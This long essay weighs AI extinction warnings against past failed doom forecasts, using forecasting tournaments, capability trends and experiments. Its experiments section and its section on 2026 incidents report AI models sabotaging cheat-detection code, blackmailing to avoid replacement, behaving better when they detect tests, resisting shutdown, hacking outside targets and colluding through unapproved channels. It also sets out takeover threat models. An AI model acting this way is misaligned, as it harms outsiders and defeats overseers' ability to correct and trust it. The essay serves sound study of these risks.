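Ehrlich projected population growth fairly well but wrongly predicted that it would lead to mass famine. Global warming is the only one of the four for which scientists have measured the mechanism and the trend and tested models against later outcomes. Those tests cover only physical changes such as temperature.

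How people respond matters in all four cases, but only the AI warning includes the claim that the dangerous systems themselves would resist correction, so that methods that worked on weaker systems would stop working.

### The argument from misaligned goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered systems that outperform people at important tasks, can make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true. Hadshar reproduces the first four figures in an overview of FRI's results on AI. In simplified form, the premises are:

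1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion (65%).
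5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the first four figures gives about 14%, and multiplying all six gives about 5%. To claim extinction, one must also assume that the systems would then kill everyone or take away what people need to live.

Modest disagreements about each premise lead to very different combined probabilities. Someone who gives all six premises 90% ends up at 53%, and someone who gives them all 50% ends up below 2%. The list also covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill, so a low combined probability does not mean AI is safe.

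Few people dispute that companies have strong incentives to build such systems, since they already sell agents that work for hours without supervision. The other premises need evidence.

### What the capability trends measure

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled about every five months between those releases. In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

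METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the test can no longer measure the best models accurately. It also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Projections are sensitive to the choice of trend. Going from 16 hours to a working month, which is about ten times as long, takes 3.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, models would reach a working month in a little over a year. At the older rate of about seven months per doubling, they would take two years.

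A long time horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person does in that time. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, unlike running a company or evading a determined opponent. A model also fails half of its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score rose from about 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Nobody knows what score, if any, would indicate that a system could escape human control.

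Short-range forecasts of AI capabilities have been fairly accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right on benchmarks of AI research and mathematics, and close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking, partly because some forecasters did not extend the existing trend. These results support the premise that capable systems are coming, but Ehrlich also had an accurate trend for population growth when he wrongly predicted mass famine. Whether AI causes harm also depends on what the systems try to do.

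### Experiments on deception and unintended goals

A model trained to score well may learn to cheat. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheats, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

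This is good evidence for a central claim in the argument, that training can produce aims its designers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that such aims are hard to prevent, because a change in the instructions removed most of the problem and the researchers had supplied the tricks themselves.

Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model managed email at a fictional company and learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways of avoiding replacement, so the figure does not indicate how often models would do this in real workplaces. In another version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55% of trials where it stated that the situation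 was real and 6.5% where it stated that it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, tests will understate the danger.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British company that tests models for deception, ran into the same problem in September 2025. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from its user, and the rate of such actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this recognition reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

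Other results have looked weaker after further examination. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that in 79 of 100 trials o3 had sabotaged a program meant to shut it down. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with instructions that clearly put shutdown ahead of finishing the task, and the resistance disappeared. They concluded that the model had been confused about which instruction mattered more, rather than trying to survive. Palisade later found that several newer models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when told not to.

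In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute criticised this research more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers then had relied on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and attributed human abilities to the animals. Later work has answered some of this criticism. In September 2026 the institute reported that it had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network, with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

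Comparing models under the same conditions provides much stronger evidence than an anecdote. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result does not support the hope that more capable models will naturally follow their instructions. However, none of these experiments shows a model keeping a goal of its own from one task to the next.

### The incidents of 2026

The blackmailed executive was fictional, but AI agents have also attacked a real company. From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

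On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April. The company had set up the tests incorrectly. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. OpenAI then reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

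These cases are better evidence than the blackmail experiment because nobody designed them to produce misbehaviour. They show that agents can harm outsiders while pursuing a goal as narrow as a better test score, and that hundreds of agents can work together without permission. People can also be slow to notice. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

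The incidents are much weaker evidence of a bid for power. The agents were already doing hacking exercises, and the reported aim of the largest attack was to understand a scoring system. People regained control in every case. Carlsmith's premise about damage concerns losses of more than $1 trillion, and the published accounts describe nothing close to that. The companies have not said how many similar tests ran without trouble, so outsiders cannot calculate how often agents do this.

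### From a break-in to extinction

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the broadest official review of the evidence, came out before these incidents. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The review found AI's overall path "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

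The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control as possible if systems learn to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. It cautions that experts differ widely on how likely this is (Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). In February the reviewers judged that current systems could not yet cause a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas (AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The July attack supports the judgement that systems were improving, but it does not overturn the judgement that they could not yet cause a full loss of control, since OpenAI could still stop its agents.

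In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, examined how an AI could kill every human being through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate overheating of the planet. They did not think nuclear weapons could do it, because people are too numerous and widely spread. They could not rule out the other two, but thought both would be immensely difficult and would not happen by accident.

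Researchers have concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control key physical systems, persuade or deceive people long enough to avoid being stopped, and keep itself running after everyone had died. Models have shown some ability to deceive. No known system could maintain power stations and chip factories without people, and no experiment has found a model trying to exterminate humanity.

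In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom". His RAND study is less reassuring about AI than that ranking suggests, because it considered only methods that the researchers could describe and would not count a war that killed billions as extinction. The argument from misaligned goals also doesn't depend on an AI having the goal of killing people. If a system took farmland and energy for other uses, people could starve over many years and might be unable to respond in the way RAND expected. Nobody has modelled that route in enough detail to test it.

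A useful model would predict how quickly a small failure spreads and when people can no longer reverse it. Researchers could check its predictions against small failures before applying it to large ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, devotes a section to loss-of-control risk assessment as one of the subjects that scientists still need to work on.

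### The same forecasters on different dangers

Researchers have no model for calculating the probabilities, so they have asked people to estimate them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had strong records on short-range questions about politics and economics. From June to October the participants made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their figures. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

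| Danger, by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

These figures are medians. About 30 AI specialists answered the AI questions and 13 nuclear specialists answered the nuclear ones, so only the superforecasters' columns show how the same people judged different dangers. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The tables give no separate figure for global warming or overpopulation. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, was 0.0043%.

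The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the medians suggests that, very roughly, an AI catastrophe would end in extinction 18% of the time and a nuclear one 2%. Forecasters pointed out that a nuclear war would mostly hit the northern hemisphere and that nobody would target remote Pacific islands. Similarly, some thought AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places.

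By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

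The mistake about AI matters because the superforecasters' low figures rested partly on an expectation of slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if machines that could fully replace human labour arrived by 2070. The specialists' median rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Faster progress is therefore a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate about fourfold, by their own reckoning, but it would still be well below the specialists'.

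Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between a person's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk, so the scores are no guide to whose view of extinction to trust. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

### Why the probabilities are weak evidence

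Nobody can check estimates of the chance of human extinction against past outcomes, as weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain. People's answers also shift with the wording of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100, the median answer was 2%. It later gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Experts may be less easily swayed, but nobody has run the same comparison on them.

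Experts sometimes give a higher probability to a narrower version of the same event. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%. Grace and colleagues asked a different group about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI systems, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

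Superforecasters' estimates of nuclear risk are also inconsistent. *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), from Open Nuclear Network, announced a later study with FRI, in which superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill over 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The 2022 estimate is higher even though its death threshold is about 80 times as high, and the extra five years cannot explain the difference.

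The choice of experts matters too. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who gave high odds of an AI disaster also tended to give high odds of one from nuclear weapons or disease, so the answers may partly reflect a general tendency to expect disaster.

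Few people changed their minds during four months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence to confirm their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

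The researchers who ran the tournament think such forecasting can be useful despite its problems. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) say that ordinary forecasting contests suit the subject badly, because results arrive too slowly and short-range questions may have little to do with the long-range danger. They add that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and ignore them otherwise. They still think forecasts that look only one to five years ahead could help governments act in time.

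One way to test long-range forecasts sooner is to look for early-warning signs that can be checked soon. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tried a version of this by asking experts for questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk. Another way is to score forecasters on how well they predict the median forecast of another skilled group, which gives them feedback within days. In the 2022 tournament, the top 20% of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.088%, and the top 20% of AI specialists put it at 0.24%. But the second group had only five members, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, which may show only that they knew their own community well.

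Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want forecasters to report what they believe even if a higher number would get more attention. Governments can decide afterwards how much caution a 1% risk deserves. Their paper therefore does not support treating the existing figures as measurements or discarding them.

### The sceptics' best reply

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise claims about AI, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact. Neither method works for extinction by AI, so forecasters are guessing, even though their numbers look precise.

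A sceptic can add that the 2026 incidents do not supply the missing evidence. Companies trained agents to hack, contained them badly and found that the agents had hacked the wrong targets. That fits LeCun's description of the incidents as mainly engineering failures. Chemical plant explosions have killed thousands of people, but nobody takes them as evidence that chemistry will kill everyone.

The reply is right about the probabilities and the missing model, but the lack of a reliable estimate is no reason to think the danger is close to zero. Calling the incidents engineering failures does not contradict the warning either, because the warning is that engineers will fail to give systems the goals they intended. The dispute is over whether engineers can keep correcting such failures as the systems become more capable. In tests, models have hidden what they were doing, which a leaking chemical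 plant does not do.

The 2026 incidents should raise a fair-minded sceptic's estimate of the risk, but only a little. Carlsmith gives a 40% probability to the premise that systems which never seek power are much harder to build. If such incidents were twice as likely when that premise is true as when it is false, the figure should rise to 57%. His overall estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would then rise from about 5% to about 7%, provided his other five figures stayed the same. Raising it much further would require evidence that a local failure can grow until people cannot reverse it, and the 2026 incidents provide very little.

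## Do AI warnings follow the same pattern as earlier ones?

There is good evidence that AI systems are improving and very little that they will kill everyone. Ben Landau-Taylor thinks popular doomsday stories typically have this gap in evidence. His April 2026 essay in Palladium, which includes his criticism of the nuclear winter models, is the clearest statement of the view that AI is only the latest in a series of these stories. The pattern he describes fits overpopulation best and AI only in part, and nobody can test its last step on AI until the 2040s.

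### Landau-Taylor's four steps

First, thinkers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Landau-Taylor accepts that their reasoning is usually sound. Second, some of them use looser arguments to describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. The careful ones call this scenario a model or an illustration, so events never prove them wrong. Third, activists, journalists and novelists spread the scenario without the caveats. Finally, most people lose interest after 20 or 30 years, although nobody has refuted the argument or announced that the danger is over.

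Some frightening ideas never get past the first step. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public hardly noticed. Landau-Taylor dates the first popular doom warning to the years after the First World War. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. The war came seven years later and killed about 7% of Europe's people, by Landau-Taylor's estimate. Baldwin was wrong about the collapse of civilisation but right to expect mass death, so if the public later lost interest, it was not because nothing had happened.

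### Testing the steps

The first step understates the nuclear danger. By 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had a war plan and an estimate of how many people it would kill, so the danger was much more than theoretical. The cobalt bomb fits better. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard described a weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactivity. For a decade or two people feared it would permanently poison the planet, but nobody built one.

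Ehrlich is the clearest example of the second step. He went from the sound point that growth must eventually stop to the claim that famine was certain in the 1970s. Russell and Snow also put dates on nuclear disaster without showing how they had reached them. Climate scientists are mostly a counterexample, since it was their projections for the following few decades that proved accurate.

Landau-Taylor thinks that AI warnings, for all their graphs, come from a group of experts who "just kind of feel a vibe" that the end is near. One of his examples is a 2020 report on when AI might transform the world, in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra admitted to assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. He is right that such reports depend on guesses, but Cotra's worst guess made powerful AI look further away. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and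 the real rate was about 200%, according to a retrospective that a reader quotes in a comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

The climate slogan about having 12 years left is the best example of the third step, and AI has a similar case. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how companies might build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers took the title for a prediction. The writers considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. A footnote explained this from the start, but they only added a clarification at the top of the page in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

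The AI Futures Project has also been inconsistent about what kind of document it writes. The introduction to *AI 2027* gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. When the organisation published a sequel in July 2026, it stressed that such documents were strategic scenarios, not prophecies, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026).

The third step, in which alarm grows as the story moves away from the experts, also doesn't fit cases where experts make the alarming statements themselves. Ehrlich's own remarks to magazines were wilder than his book. Some of the bluntest statements about AI, such as Hubinger's and Coxon's, come from people who have worked on the systems.

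The last step in Landau-Taylor's argument, that people lose faith after enough predictions fail, is the weakest. He attributes the decline of interest in nuclear winter mostly to disarmament campaigns and the end of the Cold War. If people worried less because the superpowers had stopped threatening each other, they were responding sensibly to events. Interest in overpopulation also faded as the growth rate fell, from about 2% a year in the late 1960s to about 1.3% in 2000. He counts pollution among the failed prophecies too, even though he notes that most wealthy countries made industry install the equipment that reduced it.

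Global warming became widely known in the late 1980s, so the public should have lost interest by 2018 at the latest. Landau-Taylor himself thinks people were still emotionally invested in 2021. He believes the fear has since faded but cites no polls. In 2025, 48% of Americans told Gallup that global warming would seriously threaten them in their lifetime, the highest share it had recorded. People can give that answer without feeling much anxiety, but it does not suggest that they have forgotten the subject.

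Fear of AI reached the general public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If Landau-Taylor's timetable holds, people will lose interest between about 2042 and 2052.

He asks readers to judge each warning on its technical merits and to insist on an argument with no missing steps, and he does not claim that the pattern proves any particular warning false. His standard is a good one, and the AI warning does not yet meet it.

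### Ehrlich and Yudkowsky

A Pessimists Archive essay finds the same fatalism in Ehrlich and Yudkowsky, and their tone is indeed similar. Ehrlich wrote that most of the people who would die in the greatest cataclysm in human history had already been born. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Most of those children will start kindergarten in 2027 or 2028. If they do, that will not prove him wrong, because he never said they would die first.

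Both men also proposed drastic remedies. Ehrlich supported compulsory sterilisation. In *Time* in 2023, Yudkowsky called on governments to track every advanced AI chip sold, to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. Tracking chips would burden companies but do far less harm than sterilising millions of people. An air strike on another nuclear power, however, could lead to far more deaths than India's sterilisation campaign did. If Yudkowsky's forecast is wrong, acting on it could be a much worse mistake than the policy Ehrlich supported.

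Yudkowsky is less famous than Ehrlich was. He has not been a regular guest on a hugely popular talk show, though James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please!, has imagined him as one. His influence has been greater among people who work on AI. Landau-Taylor points out that his predictions inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, among others, to create the companies now building the technology he fears. Ehrlich's warning did not speed up the population growth he feared, since his readers were more likely to have fewer children.

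AI warnings and earlier ones differ most over dates. Ehrlich gave many deadlines and later said only the timing was wrong. Yudkowsky criticises the practice of predicting when superhuman AI will arrive. Pessimists Archive asks for the latest date at which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong, and its own answer is that he never will.

In 2017, however, Yudkowsky accepted $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan in a bet that AI would end the world by 1 January 2030. If it has not, he must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation. He said at the time that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view, so losing it would not refute him, but it would be a public failure like Ehrlich's in 1990.

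### Warnings from the people building AI

Unlike Ehrlich, who studied butterflies and wrote about farming, many of the people who warn about AI know the subject at first hand, as some nuclear scientists did. Szilard, for example, had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, helped persuade the American government to start work on a bomb, and later campaigned for arms control.

Paul Christiano has a similar history. At OpenAI he helped invent a method of training models on human judgements of their answers, which made ChatGPT possible. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

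Some executives may give such warnings as advertising, as critics suspect, because saying that a product could overthrow a government makes it sound powerful. That motive does not explain the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose about $2 million in shares rather than accept a clause that would have stopped him criticising the company.

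Experience building AI also helps more with some forecasts than with others. Szilard could tell from physics that a bomb was possible, but not whether governments would use one. Similarly, Christiano's experience makes him worth listening to on how training can go wrong, but it helps him less in judging how soldiers, officials and rival companies would respond to an attempted takeover.

Many of these people also give probabilities, which Ehrlich's book did not. Qubit reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of literal extinction from misaligned AI at 10 to 30%. Anyone who gives such a figure thinks humanity will probably survive, whereas Ehrlich called the famines certain. Yudkowsky is closer to Ehrlich, because by 2022 he was writing as though extinction was almost inevitable.

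### Have AI warnings already failed?

In late 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing systems that do not end the world. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns, checked five published accusations of this kind and found that none cited a specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had proved false. She then asked for examples on Twitter and received none that met her standard.

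People did send Hastings-Woodhouse some embarrassing examples that came close to being false predictions. One was a 2023 report that proposed strict rules for models above a certain size, even though companies had already released larger ones without disaster. She thought the threshold was a mistake but not a false prediction, because a government can sensibly regulate something that will probably do no harm.

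Her search was limited. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, most of her followers already agreed with her, and her criteria were strict. She also counted only catastrophes caused by AI, which left out the most relevant failure.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who takes AI risk seriously, described that failure in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive by 2010 and, by default, to wipe out humanity. He wanted to build superintelligent AI first, as protection. In 2001 he thought his small team would create an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

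Garfinkel's third example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that would then rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that the world's economic output could rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data. Developers have since needed enormous amounts of both, which favours Hanson's view.

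Garfinkel admitted that he chose the examples because they made Yudkowsky look bad. In a comment under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he explained that he had used the cases that came to mind first, and that a full review would probably have included better ones. A critic replied that anyone who opens up a new subject will have a mixed record, while people who never make bold claims have no record to judge. Garfinkel answered that being the first to notice a danger does not make someone good at estimating how likely it is.

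Yudkowsky was early to take AI seriously, and later events have tended to support him. But he has predicted imminent extinction by a specific date before, and it did not happen. That is a reason to give his current near-certainty little weight on its own and to judge his arguments separately.

### Predictions of progress and predictions of harm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It released a small version but held back the full one, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode as a false alarm. The caution was probably unnecessary for that model, but OpenAI had warned only of limited harm, not of deaths.

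People have made many more checkable predictions about what AI systems would be able to do. The most thorough test so far is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions.

| Subject | What *AI 2027* expected in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of fixing software faults | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
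| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The AI Futures Project estimated that, overall, progress had moved at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. The mean over all 15 predictions was 75%, but the organisation preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions concerned computing power.

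In the scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. In July 2026 the organisation put the speed nearer 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70 to 90%.

The estimate jumped in November, after METR assessed Anthropic's research from inside the company and concluded that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, with most of the increase due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, this speed-up is five months ahead of their original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. They now think an AI that could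 replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

A forecasting model that assigns a 4% chance to something that then happens has performed badly, but in this case the error was an underestimate. Ehrlich only ever moved his deadlines later, whereas these forecasters moved theirs later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. It is fair to conclude that their dates are unreliable, but these changes don't show a pattern of repeatedly postponing a disaster.

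Two other records are also mixed. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) examines a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AI as capable as people by 2027. It rates three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. In 2021, Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years. Scott Alexander considers it almost entirely right in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, but he is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors and so not an independent judge. He still lists one prediction of harm that failed, a rise in propaganda written by AI.

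People who warn about AI may also have underestimated some harms. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in ordinary use would no longer behave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. The AI Futures Project accepts that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, may be a counterexample, because it called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. There are too few forecasts of harm to check whether people who warn about AI tend to exaggerate it, and their record of forecasting AI progress does not settle the question.

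### What could be scored later?

A forecast that others can score needs a recognisable event, a date, a probability and any conditions. The event is the hardest of these to define. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may mean by a date, from the first system with a particular ability to the death of everyone. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in November that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others use them to mean something much milder.

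Several people have nevertheless made forecasts that can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, turns this into a testable claim and gives it about a 6% chance. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

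| Who | What they expect | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Not stated |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government | November 2027 | 1 in 3 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | End of 2028 | Over 50% |
| Ege Erdil, an AI researcher | The same | End of 2028 | About 20% |
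| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Over 10% |

Kokotajlo and Erdil gave their figures in a conversation described in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). If such systems exist by the end of 2028, the odds that Kokotajlo is the better forecaster should rise by a factor of at least 2.5 (50% divided by 20%). If they don't, the odds that Erdil is better should rise by a factor of at least 1.6 (80% divided by 50%). Erdil also made predictions for 2027 that anyone could check, including robots that fold laundry at about human speed and an AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop.

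Early in 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse, who warns about AI herself, wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not emerge within ten years, it would be fair to say that people like her had cried wolf.

The forecasts in the table are all about what AI will be able to do, except Hubinger's, which is about a harm that would leave nobody to score it. None of the six gives odds for a smaller harm in the next year or two, although Rode and Fischbeck advised climate scientists to do something close to this. Christiano could, for example, state the chance that by the end of 2027 a group of AI agents will keep running on outside computers for a month after their developer has tried to stop them. If he said 30% and it didn't happen, that would count modestly against him, and several such forecasts would give him a record to compare with Ehrlich's.

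## Do past failed predictions make AI extinction less likely?

Few of the people who warn about AI have a long record of scored forecasts, so sceptics often judge them by other people's failed predictions. Those failures are a good reason to start with a low estimate of the danger. How low it should be depends on which past warnings one counts, and nobody has made a list that both sides would accept.

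### Why people issue so many warnings

The sceptics' best argument is about why people issue warnings, and it does not depend on a list of failed predictions. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker argues in an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people tend to think a disaster is likely if they can easily picture it, and that they give more weight to bad news than to good. He adds that commentators who predict disaster seem serious and responsible, while calmer ones seem complacent. James Lewis of CSIS thinks frightening stories attract audiences, and Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

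If they are right, a new warning is only weak evidence of danger. Believing every warning just in case can also do great harm. Pinker points out that the American government justified invading Iraq in 2003 by citing the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons.

Pinker writes that the Y2K panic "does not mean that all warnings of potential catastrophes are false alarms". He calls nuclear war and climate change real and unsolved, and counts the ozone hole among the problems the world has dealt with.

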